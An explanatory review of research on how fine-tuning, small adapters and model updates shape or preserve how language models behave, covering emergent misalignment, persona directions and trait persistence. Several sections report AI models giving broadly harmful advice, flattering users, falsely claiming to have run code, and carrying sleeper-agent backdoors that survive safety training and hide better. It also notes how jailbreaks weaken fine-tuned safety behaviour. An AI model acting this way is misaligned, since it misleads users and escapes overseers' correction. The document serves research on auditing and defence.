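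A learned way of treating people could also be more fragile than a stored fact. Adding a single direction at one layer makes many chat models refuse harmless requests, and a weight edit that wrote this direction for almost every input could have the same effect permanently. The experiments on facts can't settle whether such behaviour is more or less fragile. CounterFact tests short English statements with one subject and one object, and the MEMIT paper explicitly leaves out procedural and linguistic knowledge, which is probably closer to a way of treating people than a fact such as a tower's location is.

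## Training only one layer or a small share of the weights

A weight edit changes what a model recalls about one subject. To change how a model treats people, developers usually train it on examples instead. They can limit this training to one layer, or to far fewer weights than a layer contains, and it can still change the model's answers well beyond the topic of the examples. The training may store a new behaviour in the trained weights or select one that the rest of the model could already produce.

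### Layers, adapters and a parameter count

Training only one of the 48 layers in Qwen2.5-14B updates about 2% of the layers' weights, which is still more than 200 million parameters.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs far fewer. It freezes the original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the layer uses

W′ = W + BA

If W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, A has r rows of length d_in and B has r columns of length d_out, where r is the rank. Together they contain r × (d_in + d_out) weights. The residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B is 5,120 numbers wide, so a square matrix of that width has 26,214,400 weights. A rank-1 adapter for it has 5,120 + 5,120 = 10,240 weights, which is 0.04% of the matrix and less than a millionth of the model.

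At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so for any input x

W′x = Wx + (a·x)b

A rank-one adapter adds a vector b to a matrix's output in proportion to a·x, where x is the matrix's input and a is a row of weights. ROME's edits have the same form, but ROME computes the row to respond to one subject, such as the Space Needle. Training on thousands of varied examples can find a row that responds to almost any input. If a·x hardly varies and the matrix writes to the residual stream, the adapter adds nearly the same vector every time, which amounts to permanent steering along b. Developers also choose a multiplier for the adapter's output, so an adapter with few weights can still have a large output.

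### Bad advice that spreads to other topics

In 2025 Betley and others fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. This effect, in which narrow training makes a model's answers harmful across unrelated topics, is called emergent misalignment. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with only 6% of the answers to 48 questions that Betley and others had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

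Turner and others then produced emergent misalignment by training small adapters, the smallest of rank 1, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using the financial advice and a large multiplier setting of 256. They asked the model eight harmless questions, collected 50 answers to each, and had another language model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

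Training on the risky advice sharply raised the model's share of misaligned answers. Rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices gave similar results. A broad change in how a model advises people therefore doesn't require changes throughout its layers.

The change was broad but not total. Rao and colleagues saw no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model will help with harmful requests. The training made the model give harmful answers to innocent questions but left its handling of harmful ones much the same, even though giving careful advice and refusing dangerous requests may seem like parts of one "safe" character.

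Rao and colleagues also warn that the effect is sensitive to superficial features of the data. Their model seemed immune to a second round of risky advice only because the safe answers it had seen in between were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the immunity disappeared.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained larger, rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on each of the three kinds of bad advice, then asked the resulting models 168 questions from outside the training topics. About 27% of the medical model's answers were misaligned, compared with 35% for the finance model and 27% for the sports model.

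Insecure code had a weaker effect in Nadaf's own fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. After training, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with none before. The educational version of the code produced 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, so the contrast Betley and others had found did not appear in this model's answers.

### The same direction in separately trained models

Soligo and others reported in 2025 that separately trained adapters shifted the residual stream in similar directions. They also reported using these directions to suppress misalignment across models. If each adapter had stored its own kind of misalignment, the directions might have been unrelated.

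Nadaf compared the shifts in the residual stream caused by the three adapters that Turner and others had published. These shifts scored 0.90 for similarity, while those from matched random adapters scored 0.11. All three published adapters started from the same model, so the result doesn't show that models with different original weights would share a direction.

Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components as well as shared directions. For each of their fine-tuned models, they calculated a misaligned direction, which is the average difference between the residual stream on misaligned answers and on aligned ones. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the stream at layer 23 in the misaligned direction. Three of the 368 heads below that layer were among the five with the largest effect in all three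 models. If each top five had been drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would have been less than one in a thousand.

To test whether these heads mattered, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five heads, while each fine-tuned model wrote answers, with the outputs those heads would have had in the original model.

| Misaligned answers (%) | Medical | Finance | Sports |
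|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Top five heads restored | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Random heads in the same layers restored | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

Replacing the outputs of five of the model's 576 attention heads with those from a run of the original model removed between 41% and 75% of the misalignment. Much of the adapters' effect therefore passed through a few heads, even though the adapters had changed MLPs as well as attention. Training may still have made the decisive changes elsewhere, because the replacement also removed any effect that changes in earlier layers had on these heads' outputs. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

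The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tuned models. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one model to another, those outputs had between 59% and 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

### A persona that existed before the training

Separately trained adapters might converge because they all use something in the original model. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the same response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in the residual stream reflected how the model represented the speaker. Nadaf summarised these differences as four directions for each of four topics, and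 the directions for different topics overlapped about 650 times as much as random ones would.

Nadaf then removed these persona directions from the residual stream during fine-tuning, or added them to the original model without any fine-tuning.

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7 |
| The same, with the persona directions removed throughout training | 0.0 |
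| The same, with random directions removed instead | 27.5 |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added at rising strengths | 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 |

The last row shows that adding a vector in the right direction to the residual stream can make the model give broadly misaligned answers with its original weights. Adding a random vector of the same size produced no such answers.

The removal result is harder to interpret because removing the persona directions also eliminated the bad advice that the model was meant to learn. A measure of that narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0. The removal might have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all. The random directions matched the persona directions in number, but Nadaf did not check that they carried a similar share of the residual stream. All of these results come from one researcher's work on one model.

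Removing the persona directions after training eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf can't tell whether the fine-tuned model had learned other ways to produce the same answers or whether removal is less effective at that stage.

In another test, which restricted the weights instead of the activations, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream and blocked any update that would make them write along the persona directions. Misalignment still appeared in 26.6% of answers, compared with 26.7% without the block. One explanation is that the updates alter something else that leads existing weights to write the persona. Direct writing may also contribute, since allowing only the blocked part of each update still produced misalignment in 11.5% of answers.

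If training brings out something that was already there, the original model should also contain information about where its answers will go wrong. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning and found that these could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning strengthened the model's features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal, empathetic language and its identity as an assistant. This pattern was clearest in the middle layers. However, most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment.

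### Bringing out distress with 5% of an adapter

Training a small adapter can be enough to produce emergent misalignment, but that doesn't show whether it would be enough for any behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model needs less training to show a behaviour it already tends towards than to learn one it doesn't tend towards. They developed the method for auditors, who need to find unwanted behaviour without knowing which prompts trigger it.

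One of their cases was Gemma 3 27B. Soligo and others had found that this model expresses apparent emotional distress after several turns of conversation, which other models of similar size do not. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned it on 450 examples of distressed answers to puzzles. They gave it rank-32 adapters on its attention and MLP matrices, but updated only a fraction p of the adapter weights, which they picked uniformly at random. After 100 steps, they compared the result with training the whole adapter:

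recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction p / score after training all

Another language model rated the distress in each answer from 0 to 100. Gemma scored 15 before training, 35 after training 5% of the adapter and 39 after training all of it, which gives a recovered elicitability of 0.89. Two control behaviours, answering English questions in Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, stayed below 1 after training 5% of the adapter. Gemma needed at least 25% of the adapter to learn them to a similar degree.

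The comparison somewhat overstates how close the 5% adapter came to full training. The score was 15 before training, so the 5% adapter's score of 35 was a gain of 20 points, or 83% of the 24 points that full training added. The full adapter had also reached 61 after 20 steps before its score fell. Elsewhere in the paper, Kane and colleagues compare Gemma with Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, and put the share that Gemma needs at 15–25%. The other two models trained on the same examples and still fell short of their own full-training scores at 25%. The 5% figure is therefore not a sharp threshold, but distress consistently needed a smaller share than the controls did.

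This experiment differs from training one layer because the weights are chosen at random, so adapter weights throughout the model can change. In the usual set-up, A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so an output of the matrix can change only if its row of B contains a trained weight. At rank 32, each row of B has 32 weights, so the chance that a random 5% misses a row entirely is 0.95³², or about 19%, which leaves about 81% of the outputs able to change. The result shows that a model needs few trained weights to bring out a behaviour, but not that those weights can all be in one part of the model.

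Gemma was already somewhat distressed before training, which put the controls at a disadvantage. A test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B avoids this problem. An automated search by other researchers had found prompts that made the model falsely claim to have run code, but none in about a million attempts that made it lash out angrily at a user. Before fine-tuning, the model scored at most 1 on either behaviour. With 5% of the adapter trained, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims, 0 for the anger, and 0 for recommending hard drugs, which the search had also failed to elicit.

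Kane and colleagues also built pairs of models with 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair had a hidden fault, such as ignoring an obvious danger, that appeared only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten attempts to provoke the fault by other means failed to distinguish the two models. Training 5% of the parameters on examples that openly showed the fault distinguished them for all five faults tested. The other model in each pair had trained only on careful answers, which might have made it unusually resistant to learning the fault. But the method also distinguished plain Qwen3-14B, which had no such training, from seven models built by other researchers.

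The results support the reading that a latent behaviour is easier to bring out than a new one is to teach. A behaviour can be new even when the model has the ability it requires. Gemma can write Greek, but it lacked a tendency to do so when asked a question in English, and having the ability didn't make that behaviour easy to elicit. The model already produced the easily elicited behaviours in some situation, so training may only have had to widen the range of situations.

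### Where fine-tuning leaves its changes

When training can adjust the whole model, it may still change some layers more than others. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) used the similarity measure CKA to compare each layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model, before and after the model was trained through adapters on harmful medical advice. The early layers hardly changed. The last three changed more, and the third from last changed the most.

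The weight changes may not be concentrated in those layers, because small changes in many layers add up in the residual stream. The difference can be largest near the end even if every layer changed equally.

Ciaperoni and colleagues then tested whether the difference affected the advice. On 93 prompts describing medical emergencies, the original model recommended urgent care 29% of the time, and the harmful training lowered this by more than 10 percentage points. Replacing the fine-tuned model's residual stream with the original model's at the third layer from the end, as the fine-tuned model wrote each token, raised its rate by 11.8 points. The opposite swap lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points. A swap at the third layer from the start had no significant effect.

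Like causal tracing, the late swap can't attribute the change to a single layer. The early swap doesn't rule out a contribution from the third layer, since nearly all the retrained layers come after it and can write their changes again. Together, the swaps show that the shift was in the residual stream by the depth of the late swap and affected the answers.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found a simpler kind of trace. The researchers ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and recorded the middle layer's residual stream for the first five tokens. They subtracted the original model's values from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the results at each position. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the average difference corresponded to words such as "stocks" and "investments". Adding more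 of this difference while the model answered ordinary requests made its output resemble the training data.

This worked across 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Narrow training apparently made them add much the same vector whatever the input, as a rank-1 adapter does when a·x is nearly constant. When the researchers removed the vector, the models did worse on their training data and better on unrelated text, which suggests overfitting to examples that all share a theme. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, such as chat training. This warning applies to much of the evidence on emergent misalignment.

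Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, studied chat models and measured how much of a particular response comes from their fine-tuning. At each layer they gave the fine-tuned model's current residual stream, x(i), to both the original layer and the fine-tuned one. If c_old and c_new are the two layers' contributions, then

x(i+1) = x(i) + c_old(x(i)) + [c_new(x(i)) − c_old(x(i))]

The term in brackets is the fine-tuning component, and the term before it is the pre-training component. To get TuCo, short for tuning contribution, they add up each component over all the layers at the last token and compare the lengths of the two sums:

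TuCo = length of fine-tuning sum / (length of pre-training sum + length of fine-tuning sum)

If the sums have lengths of 10 and 90, TuCo is 0.1. The split is exact, but the pre-training component differs from what the original model would have produced on its own, because the original layer here receives a stream that fine-tuning has already altered. Contributions from different layers can also cancel in the sum, and TuCo doesn't show which layer matters most.

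The fine-tuning component influences behaviour. Making it 25% larger in Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Its size, measured by TuCo, also depends on the prompt. It was much smaller on ordinary web text than on conversations, and three kinds of jailbreak (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) reduced it in all seven models tested. One of these jailbreaks translates the harmful request into a language that is rare in the training data. TuCo was lower still when an attack succeeded, and in a Llama model with 13 billion parameters it distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.87.

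A prompt can weaken a learned behaviour such as refusal without changing the weights, by making the fine-tuned layers behave more as they did before fine-tuning. Nuti and colleagues suggest that this partly explains how jailbreaks succeed.

### Selecting a behaviour or storing one

A rank-1 adapter probably selects behaviour the model can already produce, because at each token it can only vary how much of one fixed vector it adds. It can't store the wording of reckless advice about money, medicine and whatever else a user brings up. The frozen weights have to supply nearly all of that, and Nadaf's experiment with the unmodified model shows that they can.

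Larger adapters can do more than select from what the model already has. Twenty of the 33 models with readable traces were trained on invented facts, such as false claims about baking, which the original models can't have known. Even in emergent misalignment, removing the persona directions after training left most of the misalignment in place. Training may first strengthen an existing persona and then make further changes that support it, but no experiment here followed that process from start to finish.

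Selection also explains why the original behaviour is easy to displace. The weights that produced careful advice are all still there, and subtracting BA from W′ would restore the model exactly, but users get reckless advice while the adapter is in place. Retaining the ability to behave in a certain way, even across many layers, doesn't ensure that the model will behave that way.

Control experiments show that this fragility has limits. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a second copy of their model on correct medical advice with identical adapters, and its rate of recommending urgent care did not change significantly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuning on good advice rarely made a model misaligned. A small trained change can overturn an interaction pattern when the training examples contradict it, but a change of the same size trained on other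 examples may leave the pattern intact.

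## Whether learned interaction patterns survive model updates

Developers often update deployed models for reasons unrelated to how the models treat people. Whether an interaction pattern survives depends on its source and on what the update changes. The pattern can come from the weights or from text the service adds to the prompt, and an update can alter a few weights or discard all of them.

### Patterns in weights and patterns in text

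Suppose a chatbot calls one user by her first name, keeps its answers short and never brings up her divorce. The pattern could have several sources. The weights hold tendencies that apply to every user, such as a polite tone. The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation, may ask for short answers. The rest probably comes from earlier messages or from saved notes about the user that the service inserts into the prompt.

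A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed while people chat with it, so what a chatbot seems to have learned about one user is usually stored as text, which redundant layers don't protect. For example, a service might save a note that a user doesn't want to discuss their divorce. If the service deletes the note, the model may raise the subject the next day, even though every layer is intact. A newly trained model that receives the same note may avoid the subject too, so this pattern could survive an update that replaces every weight.

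The same text can have a different effect on the new model, though. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compares how strongly persona attributes, such as gender, shift the answers of base models and of the same models after further training. The average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times as strong as in the base model. In OLMo-3, an open model family, training on example answers strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. The effects generally kept their direction.

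*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers performed more consistently across the personas given in the system prompt, but could also be less faithful to those personas. Some of this evidence compares model families that also differ in other ways. If the effect is real, an update meant only to improve maths could weaken a saved instruction to be playful.

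A pattern that depends on a prompt is also easier for a user to override. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used system prompts, steering or training to give three open models 11 personas, such as sarcastic, poetic and loving. They then added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally, and checked with a classifier whether the persona was still recognisable. The prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic helpful assistant. Steered personas held up much better in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B, and trained personas held up best on average. These tests measured resistance to contrary instructions, and Maiya and colleagues didn't test whether the trained personas would survive further training.

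### How much each kind of update changes

An "update" can mean operations that differ greatly in how much they affect patterns stored in the weights. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model.

| Update | What changes | What could preserve a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer edit | Some weights in one layer | Unchanged weights in all the other layers |
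| Adapter | Small added matrices, often in many layers | The frozen original weights, unless the adapter's output overrides them |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially every weight | Old weights that training has only slightly altered, or examples that support the pattern |
| Distillation into another model | The student's weights; the teacher's are left behind | Signs of the pattern in the teacher's outputs |
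| Newly trained model | Everything | Similar training data, rewards or instructions |

Only the one-layer edit resembles the single-layer modification in the robustness argument. The two are similar only in the number of weights involved, since small adapters can change behaviour broadly.

An update can also change a model's manner unintentionally. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued the pre-training of Llama-3-8B on raw text from various domains, using about 68.6 million tokens from each. They combined domains to make 11 variants, including a legal analyst and a literary classicist, and gave each a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. The variants had measurably different profiles, although none had trained on examples of how to treat a user. These profiles may not reflect how the variants come across in conversation, however, since Maiya and colleagues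 cite evidence that models' descriptions of themselves correlate only weakly with how people perceive them.

### When one cause removes every copy

Suppose five layers each hold a copy of a pattern, any one copy is enough to produce the behaviour, and an update destroys each copy with probability 0.3. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

Now suppose that training also has a 20% chance of suppressing the behaviour everywhere at once. With n copies,

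P(survival) = (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.3ⁿ)

and the ceiling is 80%, however large n is.

| Independent copies (invented numbers) | Survival if copies fail only separately | Survival with a 20% chance of suppression everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 91% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 79.8% |
| 10 | 99.999% | 80.0% |

A second copy raises survival by about 17 percentage points, while going from five copies to ten adds only 0.2, because the same event can disable all of them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, as when a flood knocks out two backup generators in the same basement.

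Repeated updates increase the chance of losing every copy, because lost copies are not restored. After three such updates, each copy has a 0.7³, or about 34%, chance of remaining, and the chance that at least one of the five remains is about 88%. If each update also carries the 20% risk, that chance drops to about 45%.

We have good reason to expect common causes in training, because fine-tuning adjusts whichever weights make the developer's preferred answers more likely, rather than damaging layers at random. If those answers contradict the pattern, training keeps adjusting weights until the output changes, and in the toy model one opposing layer was enough to change it. So the 20% depends on the update as well as the model. It could be close to zero for an update on unrelated material and close to 100% for an update designed to remove the pattern.

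The controlled studies of persistence below varied the data, the rewards, the size of the model or the stage of training. None of them tested whether several layers held independent copies of the trained behaviour.

### Passing a trait on through text alone

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether a learned pattern can survive an update that discards every weight that encodes it. They fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of a trait, such as sycophancy, hopelessness or "bliss" (a mystical and effusive tone), and had the resulting model answer a series of questions about personal dilemmas. They then trained the original model on those answers, had it answer questions in turn, and repeated the cycle. Because each cycle started from the original weights, only the text could carry the trait forward.

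In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the bliss trait stayed at about the same level when each cycle used 250 or 1,000 examples, and with enough data it lasted at least 20 cycles. The researchers discarded the trained weights each time and restarted from the same original model, so redundant copies of the trait in those weights can't explain the result. But the original model may have been receptive to the trait, and a replacement with a different pre-training history might not be.

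With little data, the results were erratic. The "lucky" trait, a superstitious optimism, grew stronger over the cycles with 24 seed examples but fell to almost nothing by the sixth cycle with 26. Such growth was rare overall and tended to ruin the text. In one run where it happened, the model ended up answering mostly in emojis.

Roe and colleagues got a different result with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. They took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When the weights also carried over from one cycle to the next, the lucky and bliss traits grew in many runs, sometimes to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly disappeared. Retained weights therefore matter, but in this case the traits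 persisted because each round of training on the preference data pushed the weights further towards them.

Maiya and colleagues provide evidence from models that didn't share weights. For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements and had a larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answer prompts in character. They then used DPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models to prefer those answers to their own. Finally, they trained each model on 12,000 transcripts in which it had described its own character or talked with itself.

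To compare the results, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly told each model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and had GLM judge from the answer which one it had chosen. This gave a ranking of about 150 traits for each model. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training with the "loving" statements. Using GLM as both teacher and judge may have exaggerated the agreement, a risk of circularity which they acknowledge. But the convergence suggests that a developer could recreate much of an interaction pattern in a replacement model by training it the same way. Users might then experience continuity even though nothing in the old layers had survived.

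### Why some trained behaviour fades and some lasts

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that the patterns developers add by fine-tuning are vulnerable to later training, which tends to return a model to the behaviour it had after pre-training. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their explanation rests on the amount of data. Treat the model as having learned a very large pre-training dataset and a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour. If more training disturbs it, their theory predicts that the loss of fit to each dataset D is inversely proportional to the dataset's size:

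|D| × (loss of fit to D) ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pre-training data are 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the model loses 1,000 times as much of its fit to the fine-tuning data as of its fit to the pre-training data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The theorem simplifies the process by treating the model as trained on all the data together, whereas developers train in stages.

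One test used three Llama models, each saved at three points during fine-tuning. Later versions were trained on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the outputs of later ones. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though some of the gaps were tiny. This isn't conclusive, because the two directions used different texts, and one set may have been easier to predict.

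The other test is more relevant to interaction patterns. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. A parallel version used positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first, but worsened faster once training on the bad examples began. The decline then slowed. The initial decline was also faster in larger Qwen models, across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training.

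If a bigger model held more spare copies of the safe behaviour, it should keep that behaviour for longer, so these results count somewhat against the robustness argument. They don't show that every update causes a drift back, because the second round of examples directly contradicted the first. But Ji and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmless data also weakened safety behaviour.

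Yet some fine-tuned behaviour is very hard to remove. In the 2024 Sleeper Agents study, Hubinger and others trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the hidden behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that provoke the unwanted behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers and so at hiding the behaviour.

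This persistence need not involve spare layers. If the trigger never appears in the safety training, that training rewards normal answers the model was already giving and does little to change its behaviour when the trigger is present. Likewise, a model that answers bereaved people gently may keep doing so after training on code, because the code examples don't include such conversations.

### Directions that outlast changes in behaviour

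A model can express a trait less while keeping the internal means of expressing it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied this in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. The paper adapted a method from Chen and others (2025), in which a persona vector is the direction in the residual stream that separates text in character from text out of character.

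For each snapshot they

1. had the model continue stories about a person who had the trait, such as cruelty, and about a person who had its opposite,
2. kept the coherent continuations that showed the intended character,
3. averaged the residual stream over each group at one layer, 16 or 20, and subtracted one average from the other.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. Adding these early vectors to the finished chat model still brought out the traits, even though the model had since gone through the rest of pre-training, fine-tuning on example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning. The earliest vectors pointed in a different direction from those at the end of pre-training, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, but the similarity rose steadily as pre-training continued. The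 team found a similar overall pattern in Apertus-8B, which was trained on different data with a different recipe.

The strength of the response changed much more than whether it occurred at all. Example answers reduced the effect of the "impolite" vector, probably because the examples were polite. The "evil" and "sycophantic" vectors weakened only at the DPO stage, when preference data began to penalize harmful content. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pre-training sets the persona and that later training "only tunes its volume".

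Whether a chatbot stays kind depends on how strongly the model activates its direction for kindness. That direction could last through every update while the model became steadily less kind, just as the tuned lens could still read Vicuna after its fine-tuning. Persistence is also a problem for developers, since steering or later fine-tuning could bring back a trait they have suppressed. All these snapshots come from one continuous training run, and a model that started from new random weights would have to form its own directions.

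### Values introduced during pre-training

If fine-tuned behaviour fades because it comes late and from little data, developers could introduce it earlier. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents in a pre-training set. Each reflection commented on the preceding text in light of a constitution, a written list of values for the assistant. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The data for one version included the reflections throughout pre-training, while the data for another included the same reflections only in the last stage. They then fine-tuned both versions as assistants in the same way.

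Early exposure led models to follow the constitution more closely and make safer choices in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered. Late exposure was at least as effective against jailbreaks.

Minder and colleagues then trained the models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, which had nothing to do with values. Every model, including those without any reflections, followed the constitution less closely and made worse choices in the dilemmas. The models with early exposure still did better than the others. Compliance with one set of plainly harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early exposure gave no clear protection. But when the researchers mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier fine-tuning, compliance stayed at about 2%, and the models recovered most of what they had lost on the other measures.

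So a small amount of old data did more to preserve refusals than a model's entire early history. The lasting lead in values is real, but a model that starts ahead can finish ahead even if it loses as much as the others.

In a further test, the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from the residual stream and, separately, changed the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Both changes broke refusals in all the models, while the early-exposure models kept their lead on values. Minder and colleagues say that values "sit deeper than refusals". Depth here means resistance to interference, not position in the layer stack. Removing the refusal direction is an uneven comparison, because they didn't remove a corresponding direction for values. The changed marker is better evidence, because it targeted neither refusals nor values, and values barely moved when it was changed.

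Early training helped in moral dilemmas only when the later assistant examples were in the same style as the pre-training reflections. In another experiment, the team removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early-exposure model still cited the missing articles, at 21% of its normal rate on average, while a model without reflections never did. The habit therefore survived being left out of fine-tuning but became much weaker, even though nothing in the remaining examples contradicted it.

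The models were small. Models of this size often hedge or refuse when they answer freely, so the researchers measured values from the probabilities the models gave to fixed options. It is not known whether the advantage would last through large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Updates to three layers

The choice of layers to fine-tune can affect how far a behaviour learned in one subject spreads to others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and counted how often the same behaviour appeared in other subjects. They trained every layer in some runs and only three consecutive layers in others.

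They found that the two rates follow a line once one converts them with the inverse of the normal curve, Φ⁻¹:

Φ⁻¹(rate in another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

The slope β measures how readily the learned manner spreads to other topics. When all layers were trained on unsafe medical advice, the same line described the effect on do-it-yourself advice in all five models. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the rank of an adapter mostly moved a model along its line, so changes that reduced the spread also reduced how much the model learned of the original lesson.

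The slope β for medical and do-it-yourself advice depended on which layers trained. It was 0.63 when only the bottom three layers trained and 0.37 when only the top three did. In a hypothetical case, 16% of do-it-yourself answers are unsafe before training, and training raises unsafe medical answers from 50% to 84%. Unsafe do-it-yourself answers would then rise to about 36% at a slope of 0.63, and to about 26% at 0.37. The depth of a three-layer update can therefore make a considerable difference to how much medical training affects do-it-yourself advice.

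Sycophancy, unlike unsafe advice, spread similarly whichever layers were trained. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained either the top or the bottom layers on sycophantic legal advice, it spread almost completely to finance, security and sport. If that result extends to ordinary updates, examples from a single field could change an assistant's candour in every field, even if the update left most layers untouched. The researchers did not test whether a trained manner survives a later update. They also could not explain why depth matters for unsafe advice, since steering at different layers did not reproduce the pattern.

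### Changes in deployed models

Companies rarely publish the weights of their main models, so evidence about deployed models comes mostly from company statements and comparisons of the models' answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, days after releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

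That update changed the service's tone for everyone at once, and OpenAI undid the change by returning to an earlier version. Neither step is evidence about redundancy, because OpenAI swapped whole versions. The company's explanation also concerns rewards, which are based on the model's answers and so affect any layer that contributes to them.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Those users still had their old conversations and saved notes, so the text evidently wasn't enough to preserve everything they liked. Complaints are weak evidence of how much had changed, since contented users had less reason to write, so measurements are better. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the June version directly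 answered far fewer sensitive questions.

One habit survived several updates to OpenAI's models. The company's *Where the goblins came from* describes how they developed a habit of using metaphors about goblins and other creatures. It traces this to an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, whose training had unintentionally given such metaphors high rewards. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

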